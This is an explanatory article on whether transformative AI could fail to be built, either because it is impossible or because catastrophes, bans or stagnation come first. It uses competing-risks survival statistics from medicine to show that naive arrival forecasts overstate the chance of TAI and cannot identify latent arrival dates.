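# Competing risks that could prevent transformative AI from ever being built

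## Two meanings of "never": impossible, or something else came first

Transformative AI (TAI) is artificial intelligence that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. Most forecasts of TAI give the year by which the chance of its arrival passes one half. A smaller body of work asks whether it will arrive at all, and there "never" has two meanings. Some people mean that TAI is impossible to build. Others think it is possible but expect humanity to die out, collapse for good, ban the work forever or stop inventing before anyone builds it. These beliefs rest on different evidence, since computer science and the philosophy of mind are relevant to whether TAI is possible but have almost nothing to do with the chance of a pandemic or a nuclear war. Forecasters nonetheless tend to report a single number, the never share, which is the total probability that nobody ever builds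 TAI, for any reason.

### What would have to arrive

The standard definition of TAI comes from Karnofsky's *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2016). He was setting priorities for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy and wanted a term for AI's impact, regardless of how closely it resembled a human mind. Roughly, he meant AI that sets off a change comparable to or larger than the agricultural or industrial revolution. His more detailed version has several conditions, any one of which suffices. AI could do, unaided, everything human scientists do in developing a technology that drives such a change. It could perform the tasks behind most full-time jobs, or behind more than half of the world's wages, at about the cost of employing people. Or an AI-centred technology, such as surveillance or autonomous weapons, could itself drive the change.

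Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is defined by what a system can do. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND, uses the term for systems that perform most economically valuable work at or above human level across many domains. High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) is the milestone in expert surveys, and its definition has become more demanding. In the 2012 and 2013 surveys reported in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016), it meant machines that could carry out most professions as well as a typical human. In recent surveys, it means unaided machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

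TAI could come without AGI. Karnofsky's example is a system that reads the scientific literature, proposes hypotheses and designs experiments well enough to speed up research enormously, but is useless at most other work. AGI could also come without TAI, at least for a while. Sarma and colleagues distinguish between a capability existing, being deployed, and measurably changing society. Productivity gains across American manufacturing came two to four decades after the adoption of electricity. Sarma and colleagues doubt that AI will take as long, since software spreads through the cloud almost at once, but a laboratory could still own an AGI that the law forbids it to release. So neither proving AGI impossible nor inventing it would settle the question of TAI.

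### Impossible, forestalled or merely late

A competing event is one that prevents anyone from building TAI if it happens first. A permanent event rules TAI out for good, whereas a setback only postpones it. Someone who asks whether TAI will ever exist may therefore be told "no, because it is impossible", "no, because a competing event will come first" or "yes, but late", and people often mistake the last answer for a no.

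Suppose an engineered pandemic kills everyone in 2040, before TAI is built. The pandemic is a competing event, and it prevents TAI permanently because nobody remains to resume the work. TAI may have been five years away, and the extinction would not be evidence about whether it was possible.

Suppose instead that a worldwide ban holds from 2030 to 2530 and then lapses. If research resumes and succeeds, the ban will only have delayed transformative AI. Nobody living in 2400 could tell that ban from a permanent one, and it is hard to say whether any ban could last indefinitely. A forecasting question that closes in 2100 would resolve "no" in either case. Much confusion in the field comes from reading "not by 2100" as "never".

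A collapse of civilization followed by recovery after 3,000 years counts the same as the ban if the new civilization reaches computers and then keeps going. The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses almost the same vocabulary in *The Future of Humanity* (2009). He calls a global breakdown that doesn't end humanity's prospects a "potentially recoverable setback" and distinguishes it from extinction and its equivalents, which allow no recovery.

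AI that is possible in principle but that nobody pays for is hard to classify. Investors could lose patience without any disaster or legal ban. Funding for AI has dried up before, in periods known as AI winters, and Sarma and colleagues list possible causes of another: a technical plateau, shortages of computing power, tighter credit, a public backlash and regulation. An AI winter is a setback, and it could make "never" true only if the lack of interest lasted forever, in every country and through every later change in costs, which would amount to permanent stagnation in this one field.

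### Bostrom's completion conjecture

Bostrom's technological completion conjecture gives a reason to expect neglect to end. It holds that if "scientific and technological development efforts do not effectively cease", humanity will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide. Funding decisions change the order in which capabilities appear but not the eventual set, because progress elsewhere improves instruments and deepens understanding until a neglected technology takes very little effort to develop. In the case of the impatient investors, the conjecture implies a delay, after which chips built for other purposes have become cheaper and someone tries again.

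Bostrom names two ways the conjecture could be false. A capability might be physically possible but so difficult that even endless effort would not achieve it. Or people might be able to develop something but never do so, even though science in general continues. One can also accept the conjecture but deny that its condition, that science continues, will be met.

Extinction, a collapse without recovery and permanent stagnation would all break the conjecture's proviso that research continues. A ban would do so only if it shut down research far beyond AI. If governments outlawed advanced AI alone, while chemistry, medicine and the rest of computing went on as before, the proviso would hold and the ban would be a counterexample to the conjecture. Bostrom's mechanism also works against a narrow ban, since every advance in neighbouring fields makes the forbidden work easier to do in secret.

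Bostrom notes that obtaining a capability does not mean anyone will use it in a particular way, or at all. The conjecture therefore gives more support to the eventual arrival of AGI than to an eventual transformation of the world.

In the same essay he sorts humanity's long-run prospects into four families: extinction, recurrent collapse, plateau and posthumanity. He uses "posthumanity" to mean a radical change in the human condition, such as a population above a trillion or a life expectancy above 500 years.

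Recurrent collapse means an endless cycle of ruin and rebuilding, and Bostrom doubts that it could last forever. If each cycle carries some chance that humanity advances beyond the pattern or goes extinct, and that chance does not shrink towards zero too fast, the pattern eventually gives way to one of the other futures with probability one. With a 5% chance per cycle, the chance that the pattern survives 100 cycles is about 0.6%.

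A plateau is the scenario in which transformative AI might never be built even without a catastrophe, but Bostrom finds it hard to explain how a plateau would last. Difficulty that consists of many feasible steps would only cause delay. A deliberate halt would have to be global and last tens of thousands of years, without relying on means of control so powerful that they transformed humanity themselves. He grants that a very stable political system with strong surveillance might sustain such a halt.

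Bostrom's families of scenarios do not line up exactly with the question of whether TAI will arrive. One of his plateaus lies well above the present level of technology, so AI with an impact on the scale of the industrial revolution could arrive before humanity reaches it. Posthumanity could also come through biology alone. Bostrom's view that plateaus are unlikely is therefore evidence against permanent stagnation in general, but only indirect evidence that TAI will arrive.

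### The case that it cannot be done

All of this assumes that TAI is possible. The best-known early dissenter, the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, argued in *What Computers Can't Do* (1972) that human understanding depends on bodily skill and a background sense of what matters, which nobody can write down as rules for manipulating symbols. He was criticizing the rule-based AI of his time and allowed that the brain might be another kind of mechanism, so his argument has much less force against systems that learn from examples without explicit rules.

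Landgrebe and Smith (2025) make the broader claim in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, now in its second edition, that AGI is impossible for mathematical reasons. Computers execute algorithms, and algorithms implement mathematical models, so they argue that no amount of computing power will reproduce a system's behaviour if nobody can construct an adequate model of it. In their view, human intelligence is the product of a complex system in a technical sense, one that evolves, stays out of equilibrium and has no stable set of possible states. They argue that mathematics can model such systems only partially and for limited purposes.

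In *Why machines will still not rule the world*, Landgrebe and Smith (2026) base the formal core of their argument on ergodicity. In an ergodic process, the average over one long run equals the average over many parallel runs. They borrow a gamble from economics to show how the two averages can differ. Each round multiplies a player's wealth by 1.5 or by 0.6, with equal chances. Averaged over many players, wealth grows by 5% a round, since half of 1.5 plus half of 0.6 is 1.05. But a single player who keeps playing typically loses roughly 5% a round, since the typical factor is √(1.5 × 0.6), or about 0.95. Machine learning relies on a comparable assumption, that the data a system meets in use come from the same fixed distribution as its training data. They argue that human life is not ergodic, so the distribution keeps changing, and a low error on past data does not guarantee a low error on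 future data.

The conclusion does not follow from this alone, because success is possible without a guarantee. People also learn from a past that differs from their future, and Landgrebe and Smith themselves emphasise that the human brain responds adequately to new situations without preparation.

The obvious reply is that brains are physical objects that produce intelligence, so if a computer can simulate any physical system, it can do what a brain does. Landgrebe and Smith are materialists and accept that brains are physical. They object that the simulation principle is a conjecture about physics, and that it presupposes equations and a starting state that nobody could obtain for the roughly 10²⁶ interacting particles of a brain. This is a strong answer to a plan to copy a brain particle by particle, but a weaker one to the observation that evolution made brains without any model of intelligence.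 Training a neural network is also a blind search of a kind, and engineers need not limit themselves to digital computers. Landgrebe and Smith would reply that a trained network is still a mathematical model, though an implicit one, and that it will fail on whatever its training data lack, which is a prediction that can be tested.

In a related criticism, Rapaport (2023) argues in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?* that the first edition of their book shows at most that AGI is impossible in practice with current mathematical techniques, and leaves open whether other kinds of theory could succeed. On that reading, their view belongs with Bostrom's first exception, the capability that is possible but out of reach.

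The complexity-theoretic argument of van Rooij, Guest and colleagues, in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, also belongs under the first meaning, "impossible". They accept treating human cognition as a form of computation, but object that reproducing it would take too many resources. They consider a developer who can draw as many examples as she likes of how people behave in various situations, and who must find a program that behaves the same way. They try to prove that this task is intractable, meaning that the time it takes grows so fast with the size of the problem that no real project could finish. *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (2024) identifies a gap in the proof. The informal argument concerns human behaviour, but the proof covers any distribution of examples that a computer can sample efficiently.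 A task can be intractable for arbitrary data but manageable for one particular, highly structured kind, and human behaviour is one particular kind. The reply neither shows nor claims that AGI is inevitable.

The abilities of AI systems in late 2026 bear on these arguments, though Landgrebe and Smith warn against reading much into test scores. They cite an audit of 138 problems from SWE-bench Verified, a well-known programming test, in which OpenAI found material flaws in 59.4% of the problems and signs that models had seen some solutions in training. They also concede that a bad test does not prove the ability is absent, and that models still achieve something, though less, on tests built to resist such leaks. Experts disagree about how much further these abilities will reach. In a 2025 survey that Sarma and colleagues cite, a quarter of the experts gave AI an 81% chance of solving a Millennium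 Prize Problem, one of a few famous questions in mathematics, by 2040, and another quarter gave it only 30%. Landgrebe and Smith could fairly answer that mathematics is a closed and orderly domain, unlike a conversation or a battlefield, and that success there would not refute their claim about open-ended environments.

That remaining claim matters less for TAI than for AGI. An AI that transformed science and engineering would meet Karnofsky's definition even if it could never keep up with a social conversation. Landgrebe and Smith already describe language models as very effective in software engineering when people review the output carefully. Impossibility should therefore account for only a modest part of the probability that TAI is never built, and most of the rest has to come from competing events.

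### Why the time left matters

The longer transformative AI takes to build, the more likely a competing event is to come first. Sarma and colleagues report a median forecast of 2047 for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) in a 2023 survey of AI researchers. By early 2026, the forecast on the forecasting site Metaculus was about 2033 for AGI, under a less demanding definition, and some credible forecasters, including leaders of frontier laboratories, expected AGI within one to four years.

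If a permanent competing event had, for illustration, a constant 0.2% chance of happening each year, the cumulative chance would be 0.8% over four years, about 4% over the 21 years to 2047, and 18% over a century. Someone who expects TAI by 2030 can therefore be quite gloomy about nuclear war and pandemics and still assign a small probability to "something else came first". With the same views about those risks, they would have to assign a much larger one if they expected TAI in 2150.

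The annual chance need not stay constant. The approach of TAI may itself make a ban, a war or an AI-caused disaster more likely, which would make a short wait riskier than a constant annual chance would imply. The wait also lasts until TAI, which could come well after AGI. If AGI came in 2030 and then took as long to change the economy as electricity took to change the factory, competing events could still prevent TAI until the 2050s or 2060s.

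## Cumulative incidence, and why the naive arrival curve is too high

At 0.2% a year, the chance of a permanent catastrophe within a century is 18% only if nothing else comes first. If someone builds TAI first, a later catastrophe can no longer prevent it, so the chance that the catastrophe comes first is lower than 18%. The chance of TAI has to be lowered for the same reason, because nobody can build it after a permanent catastrophe. Medical statisticians call this the problem of competing risks, since patients often die before the event being studied, and the same arithmetic applies to forecasts of TAI.

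### Relapse and death without relapse

Some patients relapse after a transplant for leukaemia. Others die of complications first, so they never relapse. If doctors watched 100 such patients for six years without losing touch with any, they could just count the relapses. But in real studies some patients move away, and others join only a year or two before the study ends.

*Nonparametric Estimation from Incomplete Observations* (Kaplan and Meier, 1958) showed how to estimate survival from such incomplete records by multiplying together the chances of getting through each successive period. *A note on competing risks in survival data analysis* (Satagopan, Ben-Porat and colleagues, 2004) gives an example in which 5 of 100 patients die at the end of the first year and 10 of the remaining 95 die in the second. The chance of surviving both years is 95% × 89.5%, or 85%. With complete records, counting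 the survivors gives the same answer, but the method becomes useful when somebody drops out. That person, whose record is called censored, counts in every period up to the last contact and in none after it. The calculation is sound if the people who drop out would have fared like those who stay. Kaplan and Meier warned that this assumption "deserves careful scrutiny".

The error arises when an analyst censors people who have died. Satagopan and colleagues use records of patients with Fanconi anaemia, an inherited disease that can lead to blood cancer. One patient was alive without blood cancer 509 months after birth, and another died without it at 522 months. An analyst who applies the Kaplan–Meier method with cancer as the only event will censor both, treating them as people who could still develop cancer, although only the first patient could.

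Kaplan and Meier allowed deaths from unrelated causes to be counted as losses, but they described the resulting figure as survival "in the absence of such losses", meaning survival if nobody died of anything else. Doctors still often read it as a patient's actual risk. Koller, Raatz and colleagues (2011), in *Competing risks and the clinical community*, reviewed 50 studies of elderly or seriously ill patients in leading medical journals. They found problems with competing events in 35, and 24 of those contained naive Kaplan–Meier estimates.

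The same mistake in a forecast of TAI produces the naive arrival curve, which treats competing events as if they merely ended observation. A forecaster draws such a curve by extrapolating computing power without accounting for the chance that no one will be left to run the computers. Surveys can produce a similar curve if they contain a disruption clause, which tells forecasters to assume no major disruption.

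### Hazard, survival and incidence

The hazard of an event is the chance that it happens in the next short interval, given that neither it nor any competing event has happened yet. If TAI has a hazard of 2% a year, and neither TAI nor a catastrophe has happened by the start of January 2040, the chance that TAI arrives that month is about a twelfth of 2%. Let h₁(t) be the hazard of TAI at time t, and h₂(t) the total hazard of all competing events, which is the sum of the separate hazards of pandemic, war and so on.

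In *Understanding competing risks*, Allignol, Schumacher and colleagues (2011) suggest thinking of hazards as momentary forces that generate a history in two steps. The sum of the hazards determines when an event happens, and their ratio at that moment determines the odds of which event it is. With annual hazards of 2% for TAI and 1% for competing events, each year that neither has happened yet there is roughly a 3% chance that one will, and the odds are two to one that it will be TAI. This approach doesn't require assuming that TAI has a latent arrival time, the date on which it would have arrived had no competing event intervened.

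Event-free survival, S(t), is the probability that nothing has happened by time t: no TAI and no competing event. In each short interval the probability shrinks in proportion to the total hazard, which gives

S(t) = exp(−∫₀ᵗ [h₁(u) + h₂(u)] du).

The cumulative incidence of event k, F_k(t), is the probability that event k has happened by time t and that no other event came before it. For event k to happen at time u, the world must first get as far as u with nothing having happened, which has probability S(u). Then the event must strike, which has probability h_k(u) du. Adding up over all the moments before t gives

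F_k(t) = ∫₀ᵗ S(u) h_k(u) du.

Adding the incidences of the two events gives

F₁(t) + F₂(t) = ∫₀ᵗ S(u) [h₁(u) + h₂(u)] du = 1 − S(t).

The last step holds because S(u) times the total hazard is the rate at which S falls, so the integral is the total drop from S(0) = 1 to S(t). So at every date, the chance that TAI came first, the chance that a competing event came first, and the chance that neither has happened yet must add up to 1. Forecasters can use this to check their numbers. For example, a 90% chance that TAI arrives by 2100 is inconsistent with a 15% chance that a competing event comes first by then, because the two add up to 105%.

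*Nonparametric Estimation of Partial Transition Probabilities in Multiple Decrement Models* (Aalen, 1978) generalised the Kaplan–Meier method to several competing events to estimate these incidences from patient records. *An Empirical Transition Matrix for Non-Homogeneous Markov Chains Based on Censored Observations* (Aalen and Johansen, 1977) covered any Markov process that moves between finitely many states. The Aalen–Johansen estimator follows the formula for F_k step by step. At each relapse, the analyst multiplies the estimated share of patients who were event-free just beforehand by the fraction of those still under observation who relapse. The sum of these products is the estimated incidence of relapse. Deaths lower the event-free share, so each death reduces what later relapses can add.

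### The inequality

The naive arrival curve, N(t), uses the hazard of TAI and leaves out the other:

N(t) = 1 − exp(−∫₀ᵗ h₁(s) ds) = ∫₀ᵗ exp(−∫₀ᵘ h₁(s) ds) h₁(u) du.

The cumulative incidence of TAI, written out in the same way, is

F₁(t) = ∫₀ᵗ exp(−∫₀ᵘ h₁(s) ds) exp(−∫₀ᵘ h₂(s) ds) h₁(u) du.

The two integrals differ by one factor, exp(−∫₀ᵘ h₂(s) ds). A hazard cannot be negative, so this factor is never more than 1. F₁(t) therefore never exceeds N(t), and the curves coincide only while the competing hazard is zero. *Estimating and comparing adverse event probabilities* (Stegherr, Schmoor and colleagues, 2020) gives this proof for side effects in drug trials.

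The naive curve N(t) is too high by at most F₂(t), the probability that a competing event has come first by date t. S(t) contains both exponential factors, so it cannot be larger than exp(−∫₀ᵗ h₁(s) ds), and N(t) therefore cannot exceed 1 − S(t), which equals F₁(t) + F₂(t). Someone who thinks a competing event has a 3% chance of coming first by 2050 can use a naive curve up to that date with an error of at most three percentage points.

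Both results compare curves built from the same TAI hazard. If a forecaster imagining a world without wars or pandemics also imagines AI research going faster or slower there, the inequality may not hold between the two forecasts.

Stegherr and colleagues add that the naive curve cannot properly be interpreted as a probability when there are competing events. If an analyst draws a naive curve for every event and adds them, the total can exceed 100%. Espuny-Pujol (2026), in *Measuring Kaplan–Meier Overestimation Under Competing Risks*, does this for 241 people with monoclonal gammopathy, a blood condition that can turn into cancer. Over 25 years, 58 (24.1%) developed the cancer, 145 died without it and 38 had neither event. The naive estimate for cancer is 38.6%, and adding the naive estimate for death brings the total to about 113%.

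### Two per cent a year against one per cent

If both hazards stay constant, the integral has a simple solution, which Koller and colleagues also use:

F₁(t) = h₁/(h₁ + h₂) × (1 − exp(−(h₁ + h₂)t)).

The fraction is the chance that when something happens, it is TAI. The bracket is the chance that something has happened by time t.

With a TAI hazard of 2% a year and a competing hazard of 1%, the naive curve reaches 1 − exp(−0.6), or 45%, by year 30. The cumulative incidence reaches two thirds of 1 − exp(−0.9), or 40%. In the long run the naive curve approaches 100%, but the cumulative incidence levels off at 67%. The table below compares this case with one in which the TAI hazard is 10% and the competing hazard is still 1%. Because of rounding, the last three columns do not always add up to 100.

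| TAI hazard | Year | Naive curve | TAI came first | Competing event came first | Neither yet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 10 | 18% | 17% | 9% | 74% |
| 2% | 30 | 45% | 40% | 20% | 41% |
| 2% | 100 | 86% | 63% | 32% | 5% |
| 2% | long run | 100% | 67% | 33% | 0% |
| 10% | 10 | 63% | 61% | 6% | 33% |
| 10% | 30 | 95% | 88% | 9% | 4% |
| 10% | long run | 100% | 91% | 9% | 0% |

In the slower case, the naive curve is only about one percentage point too high after ten years, which hardly matters for a forecast of the next decade. The error is largest when the question is whether transformative AI will ever be built, because a naive curve built from constant hazards always rises towards 100% and so gives no probability to it never being built.

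The competing hazard is the same in both cases, but the chance that a competing event comes first falls from 33% to 9% when the TAI hazard rises, because the average wait shrinks from 33 years to 9. With a constant competing hazard, the long-run probability that a competing event comes first equals that hazard multiplied by the average wait, which is 1% times 33 years in the slower case and 1% times 9 years in the faster one. In the slower case, halving the competing hazard would lower the probability from 33% to 20%, as would doubling the TAI hazard.

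A competing hazard of 1% a year is a pessimistic illustration, since without TAI it would give a 63% chance of catastrophe within a century. With the 0.2% hazard and a TAI hazard of 2%, the chance that a competing event comes first is 9% in the long run and 8% within the first century. The century figure is less than half the 18% obtained by ignoring the possibility that TAI arrives first.

These percentages equal the probability that TAI is never built only if the competing events are permanent and TAI is possible. For a forecaster who thinks there is a 5% chance that TAI is impossible, the probability in the slower case is 5% plus 33% of the remaining 95%, or about 37%.

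Koller and colleagues use an imaginary drug trial to show how easily people misread incidences. Patients on a placebo face a hazard of 1 for the disease under study and 0.5 for death from other causes, the same two-to-one ratio as in the slower TAI case. One drug halves the first hazard and leaves the second unchanged. The proportion of patients who eventually die of other causes rises from 33% to 50%, because patients live longer and so have more time to die of something else. A second drug cuts the disease hazard by 40% and the other hazard by 20%, and the proportion who die of other causes still rises, to 40%.

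Slowing AI research has the same effect. A policy that halved the TAI hazard would make a pandemic or a war more likely to come first, without making either more likely in any given year. A policy that slowed AI by 40% and cut every competing hazard by 20% would still raise the long-run share of histories in which a competing event comes first. The calculation covers only which event comes first and leaves out what TAI would do once it existed, so it is not an argument for haste.

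Real hazards are not constant, and the hazard of TAI has presumably risen a good deal in recent years. In their simulated drug trials, Stegherr and colleagues found that ignoring competing events generally caused larger errors than wrongly assuming constant hazards. In the scenario with the most competing events, the hazard of a side effect rose steeply over time. The constant-hazard formula was about 12% too low in that scenario, while the naive Kaplan–Meier estimate was on average 453% too high. We can learn little from these simulations about how fast the TAI hazard might change, but they suggest that a crude forecast that includes competing events is better than a refined one that ignores them.

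If the TAI hazard falls quickly enough, TAI may never be built even if no catastrophe occurs. Suppose the hazard starts at 2% a year and then shrinks by about 5% of itself each year as ideas run out. The cumulative hazard never exceeds 0.4, so even the naive curve never gets above 33%. This is one way to model permanent stagnation without treating it as an event with a date. The probability that TAI is never built has to include histories with neither TAI nor a catastrophe, so the safest way to calculate it is to subtract the long-run cumulative incidence of TAI from 1.

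### When the competing events strike

The size of the naive error also depends on the order of events. Espuny-Pujol shows this with two imaginary groups of 100 patients over six years. In each group 30 patients relapse, 40 die without relapsing and 30 have neither event, so the true risk of relapse is 30% in both.

In the first group, all the deaths come before any relapse, so only 60 patients are left when relapses begin. Thirty of them relapse, so the Kaplan–Meier estimate of the risk is 50%. This estimate treats the 40 dead patients as if they would have relapsed at the same rate as the survivors, which adds 20 relapses that never happened. In the second group, all the relapses come first, among the full 100 patients, so the Kaplan–Meier estimate is 30% and the later deaths don't change it. The Aalen–Johansen estimate is 30% for both groups.

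Espuny-Pujol also proves that the naive figure is exactly right throughout only when every competing event comes after the last event of interest. With the dates and the number of each kind of event fixed, the error is largest when every competing event comes first. In an example from *Statistical analysis of arthroplasty register data*, three of five patients with hip replacements need a second operation and two die without one. The true figure is 60%, but the naive estimate is 100%. It reaches 100% only if the last operation comes after both deaths. If both deaths had come after the three operations, the naive estimate would also have been 60%.

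For TAI, the equivalent of a late death is a competing event that could happen only after TAI's likely date. Such an event barely lowers the forecast. With a TAI hazard of 10% a year, TAI has an 86% chance of arriving within 20 years if there are no competing events. If the competing hazard is zero for those 20 years and 1% a year afterward, the chance that a competing event comes first is only 1.2%, compared with 9% if the 1% hazard applies from the start. The same late hazard matters far more if TAI is likely to take longer. With a TAI hazard of 2% a year, the chance that the competing event comes first rises to 22%.

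A threat that takes a century to build up, such as a slow fall in population, is a late danger of this kind. Near-term dangers matter whether TAI is forecast to arrive quickly or slowly. A 1% hazard that lasts only for the next 20 years occurs before TAI in 15% of histories when the TAI hazard is 2%, and in 8% when it is 10%.

The error in the naive figure depends on how many people have any event at all, as well as on the order of events. Espuny-Pujol compares a cohort of leukaemia patients with a cohort of liver patients. Competing events made up about the same share of all events in each, 40% and 39%, and the two cohorts were almost identical on an index of how early the competing events came. But about 58% of the leukaemia patients had some event during the study, against 11% of the liver patients. The naive figure was 7.7 points too high for the leukaemia patients and only 0.4 points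 too high for the liver patients. A naive forecast of TAI is likewise only slightly too high over any period in which probably neither TAI nor a competing event will happen, whatever the ratio of their hazards.

### One history and no sample

Medical researchers can estimate hazards because they have hundreds of patients. Humanity has only one history, in which neither TAI nor a permanent competing event has happened yet. Kaplan and Meier showed that, for a sample of one, their survival curve stays at 100% until the single record ends. If the record ends with the event, the curve drops to zero, and if it ends with a loss, the curve is undefined from then on. Applied to TAI, the method would give a 0% chance of arrival every year until the year TAI arrived, and 100% after that. Following humanity for longer does not improve the estimate.

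The competing-risks formulas therefore don't estimate the hazards for TAI. Forecasters have to get those from trends in computing, the geological record of natural disasters, the history of wars and bans, or their own judgement. If the hazards are wrong by a factor of ten, the resulting probabilities will be wrong too, even though they are consistent with one another.

They can still rule out combinations of beliefs. Suppose a forecaster gives TAI a 95% chance of arriving by 2100 if nothing intervenes, and a competing event a 10% chance of coming first by then. If the hazard of TAI is the same in both statements, the actual chance that TAI arrives by 2100 must be between 85% and 90%, not 95%. It cannot be above 90% because the probabilities of the two outcomes cannot add up to more than 1, and it cannot be below 85% because the naive curve is too high by at most the 10% chance of a competing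 event.

A forecaster who is unsure of the TAI hazard should calculate the chance that a competing event comes first under each possible hazard, then average the results. With a competing hazard of 1%, that chance is 33% if the TAI hazard is 2% and 9% if it is 10%, so a forecaster who finds the two cases equally likely should put it at 21%. Averaging the two hazards to 6% first would give only 14%, because it understates the effect of the slow case, which leaves much more time for a competing event to happen.

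Twenty years without TAI or catastrophe would also be evidence for the slow case. The probability of such a period is 55% if the TAI hazard is 2%, and 11% if it is 10%. A forecaster who began with even odds on the two cases should by then put 83% on the slow one. The forecaster's estimate of the chance that a competing event eventually comes first rises from 21% to 29%, even though the hazard of competing events has not increased.

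## Why the date AI "would have" arrived cannot be read from what happens

Even a forecaster who knew every cumulative incidence exactly could not work out from them when TAI would have arrived in a world without catastrophes. Following a million humanities instead of one would not help, because whenever a catastrophe cuts a history short, nobody learns how far away TAI was.

### Two dates, of which only the earlier is seen

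Each possible history can be modelled as having two dates. T₁ is the latent arrival time of TAI, and T₂ is when a competing event would have happened had TAI not come first. We observe only the earlier date and which event happened then. If T₁ is 2045 and T₂ is 2040, we observe a catastrophe in 2040 but not that TAI would have arrived in 2045.

The question is much older than AI. Lindqvist's *Competing Risks* (2006) traces the theory to Bernoulli's attempt in 1760 to separate the risk of dying of smallpox from other causes of death. Engineers face the same question when a maintenance crew replaces a part before it breaks, because they can no longer observe when it would have failed.

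### Tsiatis's theorem on a small example

David Cox noted the problem for two causes of failure, and Tsiatis (1975) proved the general result in *A Nonidentifiability Aspect of the Problem of Competing Risks*. For any pair of dependent latent times, there is an independent pair that gives the same probability to every possible observation. Tsiatis assumed that these probabilities were known precisely, so more data would not solve the problem.

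To build the independent pair in a simple case, suppose TAI can arrive only in 2030, in 2050 or at some later date, and a catastrophe can strike only in 2040 or after 2050, so the two never fall on the same date. Out of every 100 histories, 20 have TAI first, in 2030; 10 have a catastrophe first, in 2040; 40 have TAI first, in 2050; and 30 have neither by 2050.

These figures fit very different beliefs about the ten catastrophes. Perhaps they struck in the middle of an AI race, and without them TAI would have arrived in 2050 in all ten. Or perhaps they struck in worlds with failing governments and little research, where TAI was still far off. Either way, the latent times are dependent, because the date of TAI is related to whether a catastrophe happens in 2040.

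The independent pair uses the chance of each event at its date, given that neither event has happened yet. That chance is 20 out of 100, or 1/5, for TAI in 2030; 10 out of 80, or 1/8, for the catastrophe in 2040; and 40 out of 70, or 4/7, for TAI in 2050. The two dates are then drawn separately. TAI has a 1/5 chance of arriving in 2030 and, if it doesn't, a 4/7 chance of arriving in 2050. The catastrophe has a 1/8 chance of happening in 2040, whatever date is drawn for TAI.

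The catastrophe then comes first with probability 4/5 × 1/8, or 10%. TAI comes first in 2050 with probability 4/5 × 7/8 × 4/7, or 40%, and neither happens by 2050 with probability 4/5 × 7/8 × 3/7, or 30%. All the observable figures match, but the latent probability of TAI by 2050 is now 1 − 4/5 × 3/7, or 65.7%.

| Out of 100 histories | AI race | Failing governments | Independent pair |
|---|---|---|---|
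| TAI first in 2030 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Catastrophe first in 2040 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| TAI first in 2050 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Neither by 2050 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Catastrophes that hid a 2050 arrival | 10 | 0 | 5.7 |
| Latent probability of TAI by 2050 | 70% | 60% | 65.7% |

Tsiatis does the same in continuous time, using hazards. His independent pair of latent times has the observed hazard of TAI, so the naive arrival curve gives its probability of TAI by any date. The curve also gives the chance that TAI would have arrived by that date without competing events, but only if the actual latent times are independent.

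The two answers can be far apart. In Tsiatis's example, the probability that the latent times exceed t₁ and t₂ is exp(−0.1t₁ − 0.2t₂ − 0.1t₁t₂), and the last term makes the two times dependent. If the first risk were the only one, the chance of surviving it for ten units of time would be exp(−1), or 37%. An analyst whose only mistake is to assume independence will calculate exp(−6), or 0.25%. Tsiatis warned that independence is not confirmed when an independent model fits the data closely, because he had proved that such a model can always be made to fit.

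### Peterson's bounds

The observable probabilities still limit the latent ones. Suppose that by 2050 TAI comes first with probability 60% and a catastrophe comes first with probability 10%. The latent arrival time has passed in the 60% and has not passed in the 30% where neither event has happened. It is uncertain only in the 10% where a catastrophe came first, so the latent probability of TAI by 2050 lies between 60% and 70%. Peterson published these bounds in 1976, and they hold regardless of how the two dates depend on each other.

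The gap between the bounds is the probability that a competing event has come first, so it grows with time. With the earlier hazards of 2% a year for TAI and 1% for competing events, the latent probability of TAI within 30 years lies between 40% and 59%. The probability that TAI would ever have arrived lies between 67% and 100%, so a forecaster can learn almost nothing from it about whether catastrophes are the only obstacle.

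Some curves between the bounds are impossible, because a curve's distance above the lower bound can never shrink. The statistician Martin Crowder observed this, and Bedford and Meilijson (1997) build on it in *A Characterization of Marginal Distributions of (Possibly Dependent) Lifetime Variables*. The distance is the share of histories in which a catastrophe came first and TAI's latent date has since passed, and no history leaves that group once it has entered. For example, a forecaster might put the latent probability at the upper bound of 70% in 2050, which is 10 points above the lower bound. If by 2060 TAI has come first in 65% of histories and a catastrophe in 15%, the latent probability for 2060 must be at least 75%, although Peterson's lower bound alone would allow 65%.

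They also corrected the upper bound for cases where an event can fall on a fixed date with positive probability. In the discrete example, Peterson's formula allows a latent probability of catastrophe by 2050 of up to 70%. The true maximum is 30%, because in the 40 histories where TAI arrives in 2050, the catastrophe's date must be after 2050.

Assuming that the timing of TAI and the timing of catastrophe are independent narrows the range. If their hazards also stay in constant proportion, TAI accounts for six sevenths of the total hazard. The chance that neither has happened by 2050 is 30%, so the latent chance of no TAI is 0.3 raised to the power 6/7, or 36%, which makes the latent probability of TAI about 64%. If the proportion varies, the latent probability under independence can be anywhere from 60% to 67%, depending on how early the catastrophes come. A forecaster who says 69% is therefore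 assuming that TAI was unusually close in the histories that ended in catastrophe.

### Why independence is doubtful here

Medical researchers have good reason to doubt that competing risks are independent. Honoré and Lleras-Muney (2006) point out that smoking, obesity and heavy drinking affect the risk of both heart disease and certain cancers, and conclude that the two risks are not independent for an individual.

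TAI and catastrophe plausibly share causes too. A race between rival powers brings more money into AI and makes war more likely. Cheap computing and laboratory tools speed up research and also make it easier to build a weapon. Prosperity and stable institutions may instead speed up AI while making collapse less likely. Nobody has measured how strong these effects are, and the two kinds may partly cancel out.

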